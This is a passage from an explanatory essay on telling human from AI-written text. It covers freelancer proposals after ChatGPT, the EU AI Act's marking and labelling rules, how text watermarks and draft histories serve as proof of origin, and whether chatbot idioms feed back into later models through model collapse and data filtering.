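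*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. It covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each proposal on nine criteria, such as whether the worker had understood the task or avoided boilerplate. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker got no credit for being tailored.

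Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for 26 dollars less, when the average price was about 149 dollars. Workers who spent more time on an application wrote more tailored proposals and were more likely to complete the job. After chatbots became common, employers gave much less weight to tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, workers spent less time on the more tailored ones. The average proposal grew from 89 to 111 words, while the median time spent on an application fell from about 42 seconds to 26.

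To estimate the consequences, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market using data from before ChatGPT, then simulated it without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, because workers could compete only on price and those who charged less tended to be less able. Employers were about as well off as before, since lower wages made up for weaker workers.

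These figures come from a simulation of an extreme case. Real proposals may still carry some information, and the model estimates ability from workers' prices and effort because it can't be observed directly. The collapse in what proposals predict was observed rather than simulated, so it is the firmer result. It hurts honest workers even when nobody falsely accuses them, because employers who no longer believe a good proposal means anything give less credit to someone who still writes each one by hand.

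A scan might restore part of the signal by showing which proposals took effort, but many would be too short for Substack's button, which needs more than 100 words. A false flag could also make a worker who had picked up a chatbot's phrasing lose credit for their effort again. Other institutions face the same difficulty. In *How AI detection actually works, with Pangram’s Max Spero*, McKenzie discusses several that tacitly assumed writing took effort, including grant committees and the credit bureaus that receive people's dispute letters.

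### Should readers ignore where a text came from?

Mack Collier, a Substack writer who uses AI and refuses to apologise for it, told his readers that it improves his writing. On that view, readers should judge a post by its content, whoever wrote it. This approach would spare writers like McGraw and Lizabeth false accusations, because readers would have no reason to ask who wrote a post. It also makes sense when writers pick up phrasing from chatbots, since whether an author absorbed the phrasing or pasted it in doesn't change whether the argument is clear or true.

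Judging a text without considering who wrote it works best when the reader can check the text. Readers can test a recipe or a guide to fixing a bicycle by following it. This approach works badly for a memoir, a product review or a report of what somebody saw, because the reader is relying on the writer having had the experience. That experience is part of what the text claims, so a chatbot's version would be false even if every sentence were plausible.

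A second difficulty is that nobody can judge content without reading it first. Readers have time for only a few of the posts available to them, and an author's effort used to be a rough reason to start reading one. Spero's question about the newsletter is about this choice, and the advice to judge content doesn't answer it. It also doesn't help an employer on Freelancer.com, who wants a program that works and reads the letter only to guess who can write that program.

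Whether a person or a chatbot wrote a post matters for some purposes, but wording is a poor way for a reader to tell, and a scan result is only as good as the judgement applied to it. Readers who pay for one person's thoughts can reasonably ask how the writer works, and the "How I make this" statement at least gives them an answer. Readers who merely find a post dull and formulaic can stop reading without deciding who wrote it.

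Neil Clarke, who edits the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, follows roughly this rule under much greater pressure. His magazine received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when he had to close submissions for a time. He does not run detectors on manuscripts, though he thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings. "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation," he told NPR. But a writer can't dispute a suspicion that nobody mentions. McGraw's client at least told her about the flag, so she could say that she had written every word.

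## Marks, records and disclosure: the European code and other proofs of origin

McGraw could tell her client that she had written every word, but she could not prove it from the text. *Provenance* is evidence of a text's origin that does not rest on its style, such as a watermark, a draft history or a disclosure. European Union law has required some of this evidence since August 2026.

### What Article 50 requires

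Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, *providers*, the companies that supply AI systems, must put a machine-readable mark on what their systems generate and make that mark detectable. *Deployers*, the organisations and professionals who use those systems, must tell readers when AI has generated or altered a text published to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026).

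On 20 July the European Commission (2026) published guidelines on how it interprets these duties. Under the guidelines, public interest covers politics, health, consumer safety and almost any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. A newspaper that posts an AI summary of its own article about a town council has to label the summary. A fantasy novel, an ordinary product description or a consultant's advice to a client needs no label.

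Both groups have exceptions. Providers need not mark text when the system only does "standard editing", such as correcting grammar or polishing style slightly. Translations are also exempt, but summaries are not, nor are rewrites that change style, structure and meaning. In Malik and Awan's blog experiment, correcting grammar disguised the author far less than a full rewrite did, so the Commission requires marking from roughly the point where a writer's voice starts to disappear.

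Deployers can leave off the label if someone with relevant knowledge has examined the substance of the text, including its facts, and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. A spelling check is not enough, and if AI makes a substantive change after the editor signs off, the duty to label applies again. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), publishers that follow the official code of practice must document their review procedure, but not each review.

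An article without a label may still be a chatbot's work. If the publisher has obeyed the law, the missing label means only that a person wrote the article or that somebody checked it and takes responsibility for it. This protects readers reasonably well against unchecked claims, but it doesn't help a Substack subscriber who is paying for a particular person's thoughts.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

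The law doesn't prescribe a technique, but companies can turn to a voluntary code for one. Six independent experts drafted the code with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). It came out on 10 June, and in early July the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, judged it adequate. Signing doesn't prove compliance, but the law firm Reed Smith expects signatories to face more predictable enforcement and possibly lower fines.

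The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) asks for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark in images. Text that people copy and paste can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only when it is longer than 200 tokens (about 150 English words). The drafters concede that watermarks may be less reliable in shorter texts than in very long documents. They also considered software that looks for AI text without relying on a mark, but decided it was not yet mature enough to satisfy the law. Six weeks later, Substack gave its readers software of that kind.

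From 2 August, deployers had to label their texts and any newly launched system had to mark its output. The labelling duty depends on the date of publication, so an article that a chatbot drafted in July and a website published in August needs a label. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service, so that readers don't have to try each company's detector.

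By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission's list. Of these, 103 had signed the part on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The part on labelling had 219 signatories, including several Greek and Lithuanian news sites. The list doesn't include xAI or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. These companies have the same legal duties for text that people use in the EU, but must persuade regulators in some other way that they comply.

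### What the companies do with text

Anthropic puts an invisible watermark in text by Claude models launched since 2 August, worldwide. It says the mark survives copying and light editing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*). Users can't switch it off, according to GeekWire. On 5 October, OpenAI announced a watermark for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. It applies only to users in the EU, but developers who build on OpenAI's models can opt in. OpenAI's own tests found that editing can weaken the mark (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). Google has released its text watermark, SynthID Text, as open-source software.

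Ordinary readers mostly can't check for any of these marks. Google's public verification tool covers images, video and audio but not pasted text, according to a guide by the editing company Vappingo. Claude's detector was still in private preview in early November, according to the consultancy Timewell (2026). On the day the grace period ended, Scott Aaronson, who used to work on watermarking at OpenAI, said he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

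The official documents differ on who should be able to use detectors. In its guidelines, the European Commission says that a mark without a means of detection does not satisfy the law, and that the means must be available to the people who may see the text. But Bontcheva and colleagues let companies restrict detectors for pasted text to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and regulators, until the technology improves. They worry that a weak result could mislead a layperson, which is fair after what happened with percentages on Substack. But under this restriction, an accused writer may have no way to run the test for now.

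### How a text watermark works

A chatbot writes one token at a time. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A watermark interferes slightly with the draw. A simple published scheme works like this:

1. The software combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a number that looks random.
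2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into two halves, one favoured and one not. After a different token, the split is different.
3. It raises the probabilities of the favoured tokens and then draws the next one.
4. Later, a detector that has the key recreates the split at each position and counts the favoured tokens.

If the favoured half had probability p before step 3, its new probability is

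new p = p × e^δ / (p × e^δ + 1 − p)

where δ sets the strength of the mark. With δ = 2, an even choice becomes 88% favoured. When the model is 99% sure that the next word is "Paris" and "Paris" is not favoured, it still writes "Paris" 93% of the time. The mark therefore sits mainly in places where several words would do.

In unmarked text, about half of the tokens will be favoured by chance. The detector measures how far the count G, out of T tokens, exceeds that half:

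z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

If 140 of 200 tokens are favoured, z is 5.7, and the probability of getting that many by luck is less than one in 100 million. With 35 of 50, the share is the same, but z is only 2.8, and a result this high would happen by luck in about one in 300 texts. The drafters exempted very short texts for this reason.

Some watermarks slightly raise the probabilities of certain words, and some users feared that this would make Claude's writing worse. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts rejected this claim. Aaronson devised a watermark that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The key gives each candidate word a random-looking number r between 0 and 1, and the software picks the word with the highest value of r^(1/p), where p is the word's probability. Say "shows" has p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, and "suggests" has p = 0.3 and r = 0.8. The values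 are 0.37 and 0.48, so the software writes "suggests". Over many random numbers, it still picks "shows" 70% of the time. The detector recalculates r for each word in the text, and in watermarked text these numbers are higher overall than chance would make them.

### Why writing like a chatbot does not trigger it

Someone who has picked up "underscore" from ChatGPT doesn't know which words the key favours. It might favour "underscore" after "findings" but not after "results". About half of the tokens they write will be favoured whatever their habits, as in a novel from 1850. The false-positive rate is calculated from this proportion, not estimated from a collection of old human writing, so changes in how people write can't make it out of date.

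An honest writer's text can still score high, for example if it quotes a long passage from a chatbot. A phrase repeated ten times could count ten times, unless the detector counts each combination of words once. In theory, a heavy chatbot user could absorb some of the favoured word pairs, but the bias is spread over so many pairs that nobody is likely to learn enough of them to matter. Using many companies' detectors also makes a false flag more likely. If each wrongly flags one text in 10,000, twenty of them together would wrongly flag about one in 500.

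A more common problem is a mark that is correct but misleading. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude marks text it has only proofread, which the law permits but doesn't require. A light correction should leave only a faint mark, because Claude copies most of the words. But when a second-language writer asks for smoother English, Claude chooses more of the words and may leave a clear mark on the writer's own argument. The law firm Holland & Hart warns lawyers that a watermark in a court filing doesn't establish who did the research or developed the argument.

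### What a missing mark means

Changing a word in a marked text spoils two of the detector's checks, because each check depends on a word and the one before it. If a student replaces three words in ten at random, about half of the pairs survive, and the share of favoured tokens falls from 70% to about 60%. In a 200-token answer, z drops from 5.7 to 2.8, which is weak evidence. In a 1,000-token essay it would still be 6.2, so the mark can be detected in a long text even after a good deal of editing by hand.

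Watermarks are unlikely to survive a full rewrite by another model that adds no mark of its own. Anyone can also run an open-weight model on their own computer and leave the watermark out. OpenAI's watermark so far covers only the EU, so most ChatGPT text in circulation has none.

Suppose half the essays in a teacher's pile were written by chatbots, and 40% of those still have a readable watermark. An essay without one then has a 37.5% chance of being a chatbot's, down from 50%, which is far too small a drop to clear anybody. Watermarks can be used without falsely accusing writers, but a missing watermark can't prove to a suspicious reader that a person wrote the essay.

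### The ecologist who could show her drafts

In November 2023 the ecologist Lizzie Wolkovich received reviews of a paper on grafted grapevines. One reviewer, in about 150 words, called it "obviously ChatGPT". The editor wasn't sure, but found the writing style unusual. Neither explained why they thought so. In a column that Dementia Researcher republished from *Nature*, Wolkovich says she hadn't used ChatGPT for a word of it.

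She had unusually good evidence. She writes in plain-text files and tracks them with Git, which programmers use to record successive versions of their code. Each time she saved a version, she added a short note, such as "finally writing!" or "Another 25 mins of writing progress!". Within two days of receiving the reviews, she had collected these notes in a file with a name about trying to prove she was not a chatbot.

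Wolkovich disliked the idea of spending her time on such proof, though, and asked colleagues for their views. She also contacted a senior editor, as she describes in *I've been mistaken for a chatbot*, a longer account on a statistics blog. The journal already allowed authors to use ChatGPT if they disclosed it, so the reviewer may not have meant the remark as a serious charge. But Wolkovich had disclosed nothing, so she took it as an accusation of lying. The editor also suggested changing some phrases, including "the tyranny of terroir", to make the paper seem less like ChatGPT to reviewers. She wondered where that would end if chatbots then learned from her new wording and she had to change it again.

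Wolkovich now uses Git for everything she writes, from the first day, and calls it a paper trail rather than an ironclad system. Git calculates a fingerprint for each version that depends on all the earlier ones, so changing an old version changes every fingerprint after it. But the dates come from the author's computer, and an author can build a false history before showing it to anyone. Uploading each version to a site such as GitHub soon after writing it makes this harder, because the company then holds a copy and a record of when it arrived. Even so, a determined cheat could have a coding agent produce an outline, some clumsy paragraphs and three weeks of revisions, then upload a few each evening.

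### Recording the writing itself

Git stores a version only when the writer saves one, while other software, such as Google Docs, records a document's history continuously. Add-ons can replay that history to show text being typed, deleted and moved, and some also mark pasted passages. These records are the only common evidence that can distinguish people who have picked up a chatbot's style from people who used a chatbot, since a teacher can watch a student type "underscore", delete it and put it back.

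It is also the most intrusive, because the recording contains the sentences the writer deleted, the hours they worked and every long pause. People's typing rhythms differ enough to identify them, and a change in rhythm can reflect illness or injury. A student who hands over such a file to answer a suspicion about one essay reveals much more than whether they wrote it. By contrast, the European Commission tells providers not to process information about a text's creator when they mark or detect it, so a watermark should identify the company's model but not any user's account.

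Faking a recording takes more work than faking a declaration, though not much more. At 40 words a minute, a person can copy a 1,500-word essay from a second screen in under 40 minutes. A suspicious reader might notice that the text was typed in order with few revisions, but a script can type with pauses and mistakes, and a chatbot can supply the revisions. A recording can also make an innocent writer look guilty. Lizabeth drafted a Substack post offline in a notes app, so a recording would have shown the finished text arriving all at once. The same could happen to anyone who dictates or writes on paper.

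A recording of the writing process is most convincing when the writer had no reason to fake it. An ordinary version history from before anyone doubted the writer is better evidence than a polished one that a student knew would be inspected. If universities made recording compulsory, they would give students a reason to fake the recordings.

### Asking the author instead

Some institutions have stopped trying to establish who wrote the words. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets authors use AI as much as they like for its 2027 edition, but an author must explain each paper on video. The programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The experimental rules also limit each author to five submissions and make submissions public, with names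 attached. Even so, the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous editions.

The video tests understanding, which the committee says is at risk. Nobody has to judge the prose, so a paper by someone who has absorbed a chatbot's style is treated like any other. But an author can rehearse an explanation that a chatbot prepared, and viewers of a recording can't ask follow-up questions. If each video lasted ten minutes, watching all 1,665 once would take about 280 hours, although reviewers can share the work.

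An oral examination lets a teacher ask follow-up questions. A student who wrote an essay can usually say why one argument comes before another or what they left out. This doesn't prove authorship, since a diligent student could study a chatbot's essay until they understood it, but many teachers would settle for that understanding. However, examining 200 students for fifteen minutes each takes 50 hours. Nervous speakers and people working in a second language may also do badly for reasons unrelated to the essay. For Jenny Campbell, the deaf writer whom Reddit users kept accusing, an oral test would replace writing, her strongest form, with speech, which she has always found difficult.

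A declaration takes almost no effort to make. In 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, began licensing a "Human Authored" mark to members who state that a person wrote the text of their book. Some American judges make lawyers disclose any use of AI in a filing, and others want them to certify that they have checked the AI's facts and citations. Certification is easier to enforce than disclosure, because a judge can check whether a cited case exists.

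A declaration of authorship is harder to check, and a liar can sign it as quickly as an honest person. It deters lying only if

chance of exposure × loss if exposed > gain from lying

If a false statement helps a writer win a €5,000 contract and exposure would cost them €50,000 in later work, they can expect to lose money by lying only if the chance of exposure is more than 10%. It may well be that high for a professional whose collaborators and editors see drafts, but it is close to zero for an anonymous account selling its first e-book. A signature is therefore worth most from people with a reputation to lose, and newcomers gain least from it, although readers suspect them most readily.

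### What each kind of evidence is good for

The table assumes that the evidence is working as intended.

| Evidence | What it supports | Who can use it | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark found | A particular company's model produced many of the words | The company, and experts it admits | AI companies, and writers who used AI only to edit |
| No watermark found | Very little | As above | Writers who hoped it would clear them |
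| Label on a published text | AI generated or altered the text, and the review exception did not apply | Any reader | Publishers |
| Draft history | The text grew over time | Anyone the writer shows it to | The writer, in forethought |
| Keystroke recording | A person typed the text, with these revisions | Usually a teacher or employer | The writer, in privacy |
| Video or oral examination | The author understands the work | The committee or examiner | Both sides, in time |
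| Signed declaration | The writer accepts the consequences of a lie | Any reader | The writer, if it is false |

Only the watermark and the label put much of the burden on the companies or publishers that use AI. The others mostly require honest writers to do extra work or give something up, and the writers under most suspicion have to do so most often. A watermark will not wrongly flag someone who has picked up a chatbot's manner after years of heavy use, but its absence won't persuade a reader who thinks the prose sounds like ChatGPT. A recording of the writing process might, but the writer probably didn't make one.

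Institutions can reduce that burden by using time-consuming evidence sparingly. In the earlier example of a university that checks 1,000 texts, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate flagged 95 AI-written texts and 9 human ones. Talking to those 104 students for fifteen minutes each would take 26 hours, compared with 250 hours for all 1,000. The nine honest students could explain their work before anyone accused them, and bring any drafts they had. If the university also invited some students at random, an invitation would no longer amount to an accusation.

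## Whether the change feeds back into the models

Like teachers and editors, AI companies need to know where a text came from. They train new models on text from the web, and some of it now comes from older models or from people who have picked up those models' habits. The habits could grow stronger with each new model. For that to happen, chatbot output has to reach people, their language has to shift, developers have to collect that language, and the next model has to learn from it.

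### The evidence for each link

According to Pew Research Center, about half of American adults use chatbots, and 24% use them daily. Everyone else comes across chatbot prose on web pages.

The evidence that people's own language shifts comes mainly from the podcasts and the picture game. Yakura and colleagues found that in science and technology podcasts, "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", unlike "delve", have stayed above their controls. But podcasts are speech, while developers mostly collect writing, and nobody has measured a lasting change in what people write unaided.

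The easiest step to establish is the collection of text for training. Common Crawl archives pages regardless of who wrote them, and more than a third of its recent dated pages look AI-written. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) predicts that the AI share will keep growing. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that social media has become one of the fastest-growing sources of new training text. These collections must also include writing by people who have picked up chatbot idioms, but the amount is unknown.

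It is least clear whether the next model learns the idioms from this text. A model learns how often words occur during pre-training, so a corpus with more "underscore" should produce a base model that uses the word more. But in the comparison described earlier, the base versions of Llama 3, released in 2024, mostly lacked the chatbot style, so they had evidently not picked up much of it from raw web text. There is more AI text on the web now, so this result may be out of date.

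Chatbot idioms can also pass from model to model without people picking them up, because developers deliberately put model-written text into training data. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), researchers trained more than 1,000 models. When a model had rephrased a third of the training text and the rest came from the web, a new model reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone, at least when there was a lot of data. The best share of rephrased text was about 30%. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that companies also add the output of reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1. If a future model writes like its predecessors, model-written training data is a more likely cause than people having picked up chatbot idioms.

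### What happens when models learn from models

Most research on this feedback looks at an extreme case, in which each model trains on the previous model's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the result *model collapse* in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. At first the models lose rare items. Later their output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

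Rare items go first because of chance. If a word has frequency π, the probability that it is missing from a training set of n words is

probability of missing = (1 − π)ⁿ

A word that makes up one in a million of a model's output has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of a million words. A word ten times as common is missing from only about one in 22,000 samples. A model trained from scratch on a sample without the word cannot learn it, so no later generation of models can bring it back.

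Shumailov's team fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They had it write a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next copy on that, and repeated the process. The model trained on the original articles had a perplexity of 34 on real Wikipedia text, where a higher number means worse predictions. The models trained on generated text scored 20 to 28 points higher. When the team included a random 10% of the original text in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

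Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that new text on the web does not replace old text. They trained small language models on a collection of children's stories and had each model write as many stories as the collection contained. Before training the next model, they either replaced the old data with the new stories or added the new stories to it. Error rose with each round of replacement but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated.

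They also proved a version of this for linear models, which fit a straight-line relationship to data. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of squared error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, the batch added in round i is only one i-th of the data. Its random error counts for one i-th as much, and for 1/i² after squaring. The total is then at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

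times the error of the first model, however many rounds follow.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rather than people, wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows that models can retain their starting material, whoever wrote it. Accumulation also worked less well for images of faces, where error rose slowly and the models stopped generating details such as glasses.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) shows mathematically that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with the result from Gerstgrasser's team because the two papers measure different things. *Strong Model Collapse* keeps the amount of data fixed and compares a model trained on a mixture with one trained only on real data, while Gerstgrasser's team tests whether error keeps growing from round to round. A model can do somewhat worse than it would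 have on purely human text without getting worse each round. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) likewise argues that much depends on whether new data replace old data or are added to them, and on how much real data remains. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but also constructs models that collapse anyway.

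A constant supply of new human text also stops the decline. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) measured how many of the rare words in the first training set remained after many generations. It used two chains of models, one that counted which words follow which in Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and one that used OPT-125m on Wikipedia text.

| Fresh human text in each round | Rare words left, counting model (12 rounds) | Rare words left, OPT-125m (10 rounds) |
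|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 59% |
| 10% | 49% | 69% |
| 30% | 75% | 81% |
| 50% | 86% | 89% |

OPT-125m kept more of the words because each generation started again from Meta's original model, which had already been trained on them. All these models are very small by current standards, and the experiments are better evidence of mechanisms than of how fast a commercial model would decline.

Training models on their own output can degrade grammar as well as vocabulary, though sentence structure may become more regular first. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on their own output for ten generations and measured, among other things, how consistently similar meanings received similar sentence structures. The score rose to 0.47 over three generations, then fell to 0.31. The only filter that prevented the fall used another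 model to rate each passage on whether a reader could recover its content. Keeping a random 70% of passages did not help.

Model collapse and the spread of chatbot idioms are separate problems. A model could keep every rare word in English and still write "underscore" ten times too often. Research on collapse explains how variety disappears, but not what would make an idiom more common.

### Human language as an anchor

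Remedies for model collapse rely on human text to keep models close to the original distribution. Yakura's team argues that human language can no longer be an independent reference, because models now influence it. On this view, people and chatbots form a single system, and text that a person wrote unaided may still show patterns typical of chatbots.

The argument is right in principle, but its force depends on which features of language human speech has to preserve in a model. Podcasters who say "delve" 50% more often than before still know all the rare words they knew in 2021, so their speech would protect a model against collapse almost as well as it did then. As far as anyone has measured, human speech has shifted toward chatbot usage in only a few dozen words.

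Le worries more about the supply of knowledge. In Le's mathematical model, people either find out a fact themselves, which takes effort c, or ask a chatbot, which takes almost none. They switch to whichever leaves them better off, and what they write trains the next chatbot. More people ask until the chatbot is right only 1 − c of the time. If the effort of finding out equals 0.3 of the value of a correct answer, the chatbot ends up right 70% of the time and people are no better off than before it existed. When the effort differs between people, those who find research hardest do gain, and easy ways of checking answers help everyone. Le has not tested this with real users. Something similar could happen to phrasing, since a person who asks a chatbot for the right words adds none of their own to the next training set.

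Yakura's simulation models how one source can change the word choice of a whole population. At the start, 10% of its 2,000 speakers prefer a particular synonym. At each step, a random speaker copies a random neighbour or, one time in 200, ignores the neighbours and chooses again with the original 10% probability. After 100 rounds, the researchers add a hub that always uses the synonym and is linked to between 0.5% and 10% of the speakers, then run 300 more rounds. For comparison, they replace the hub with a speaker who also always uses the synonym but has only the usual six neighbours.

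Speakers linked to the hub have seven sources to copy, so each copies the hub about one time in seven. When the hub is linked to 10% of the population, those 200 people copy it directly about 29 times a round, compared with about once for an ordinary speaker. This is why the hub's synonym spreads so much further. At 0.5% coverage, the hub has only ten links and gets about 1.4 direct copies a round, so its advantage comes from its reach, not from anything special about a machine. The hub never changes its own usage, so the simulation covers how a model influences people but not how people influence the model.

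### An invented example of the whole loop

The numbers in this example are invented, to show how the links combine. People use an idiom once per 10,000 words and models use it 10 times. In each generation, people move 5% of the way towards the models' rate. The next model's rate is the average of its training text, which is 70% human and 30% model-written. With h for the human rate and m for the model rate:

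new h = 0.95 × h + 0.05 × m

new m = 0.7 × h + 0.3 × m

After one generation, the human rate (h) is 1.45 and the model rate (m) is 3.7. After three, they are 1.59 and 1.73, and both settle at 1.6. These two steps keep 14h + m at its starting value of 24, so when both rates equal r, 15r = 24 and r = 1.6. The loop therefore raises human use by 60% permanently, but not indefinitely.

If post-training multiplies each new model's rate by 1.5, the second line becomes new m = 1.5 × (0.7 × h + 0.3 × m), and neither rate levels off. Both eventually grow by about 4% a generation, doubling every 18 generations, and models use the idiom about 1.8 times as often as people do.

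The table shows what happens if the developers change the training text.

| Training text | No push from post-training | Post-training multiplies by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% current human, 30% model | Settles at 1.6 | Grows 4% a generation |
| All current human, after a perfect filter | Settles at 1.43 | Grows 2% a generation |
| 50% current human, 20% human from before ChatGPT, 30% model | Slowly returns to 1 | Grows 1.6% a generation |

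The middle row illustrates the anchor argument. Even if developers could remove every sentence a model wrote, the idiom would not return to its old rate, because people picked it up from the first model and now use it themselves. The old text in the last row does bring the rate back down, if post-training doesn't raise it. If post-training does raise it, pre-ChatGPT text would have to make up more than a third of the mix to stop the growth.

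The 5% is a plausible guess, because it makes human use rise by 45% in the first generation, close to the 47% rise in "delve" that Anderson and colleagues found in podcasts. But "delve" was an extreme case and its use has since declined, whereas people in the example never drop a habit on their own.

### What holds the loop back

People drop words once they hear that those words sound like AI, as the decline of "delve" in speech suggests. But they only avoid the words they notice. Scientific authors used "significant" more and more while they were cutting "delve".

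Developers can act faster than speakers, and GPT-5 no longer overuses "delve". Yakura's team attributes the drop to OpenAI reacting to the word's notoriety, although it could also be a side effect of other changes in training. Models also change for reasons unrelated to complaints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra share fewer than half of their idioms, so most idioms are gone long before 18 generations have passed. This turnover is probably the strongest limit on the feedback, but something broader, such as a tendency toward smooth, emphatic prose, may persist while the words change.

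Post-training can weaken or strengthen the feedback. In Juzek and Ward's experiment "nuanced" became about 86 times as common, which makes a 50% rise in the raw data look trivial. If post-training pushes an idiom to a level that depends only on what raters like, human drift hardly affects the models and there is no feedback, though people may keep moving towards the models. If it multiplies whatever rate it finds, the drift carries over to the models, as in the example. Researchers could find out which happens by training small base models on corpora with different amounts of an idiom and then post-training them identically. Nobody seems to have done this.

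People can also influence post-training more slowly, through the raters. The tastes of this small group may already be affecting how people who never met them speak. If raters' tastes then shift towards chatbot prose, their ratings would reward more of it. This is also conjecture.

Archives from before ChatGPT are the only source that chatbots cannot have changed. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* uses web text from before 2023 because it should contain little AI text, and Tripto's team took its YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019 for the same reason. But archives go out of date. In one experiment, Le trained successive generations of OPT-125m on where 2,000 fictional people lived, and 40% of those people moved in each generation. When each model continued from the last one's weights and 30% of its training text was current, it named a former city for 21% of the people. Developers need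 recent writing to teach models recent facts, so they cannot rely on archives alone.

### Filters that could discard human writing

Developers who want recent text without the chatbots' share could run a detector over it. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested this on two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. A detector gives each text a probability q of being machine-written, and the method draws training texts at random with weights

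weight ∝ (1 − q)ᵇ

where b is 1 or more. At b = 1, a text with q = 0.9 is nine times less likely to be drawn than one with q = 0.1, and at b = 2 it is 81 times less likely. This prevented collapse. When human and machine text were equally common, the models even did better than with a perfect filter, because some of the machine text was useful.

The experiment did not record which human texts the detector wrongly scored as machine-written. Its scores leaned towards "machine" because only 29% of its training examples, which came from a collection called MAGE, were human. It was right about 86% of the time on unfamiliar kinds of text. In the Wordvice test by Park and colleagues, a detector also called MAGE, presumably trained on the same collection, flagged as machine-written about 22% of documents that second-language writers had written before ChatGPT. Filtering a corpus with a detector like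 that would make it more native-sounding as well as more human.

At Open Pangram's false-positive rate of roughly 1%, a filter would remove about 150 billion of the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3. That loss would do no harm if it were spread evenly, but it is unlikely to be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of human text comes from people who have absorbed a chatbot idiom and use it 4 times per 10,000 words, while everyone else uses it once. The average is 1.3 uses per 10,000 words. If the filter discards 30% of the first group's text and 1% of the rest, the average falls to 1.22. The filter would slow the feedback loop by leaving out some of heavy chatbot users' own writing, along with whatever it contains that others don't know.

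Statistical guarantees may not protect these writers. *A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering* (2026) warns that a detector with excellent test scores can still make many false accusations across thousands of documents. Its method limits the expected share of AI text among the documents classified as human. This limit applies only to the documents a company keeps, so the company could meet it by throwing out everything doubtful.

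Ordinary quality filters may have the opposite effect. Many keep text that a language model scores as predictable, and chatbot prose is predictable. In Le's experiments on generated text, the half of OPT-125m's samples to which the model gave the highest probability kept 5% of the rare words, compared with 57% for a random half. Tripto's team ran standard filters over YouTube comments by people and by models. The filters kept human comments about as often as the most varied model-written ones, and more often than those from a single model. But they favoured structured, informative text over casual talk, and the human comments were too old to contain any chatbot idioms.

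No published study seems to show that a company's filter has discarded human writing because it sounded like a chatbot's. Companies say little about their filters, so this is not very reassuring. The closest evidence is a simulation by Ren's team, in which a classifier trained on old human writing rejected more and more of the newer human writing. Running a company's filter on the supervised essays proposed earlier for testing detectors would also show whether it keeps less of the writing by heavy chatbot users than of everyone else's.
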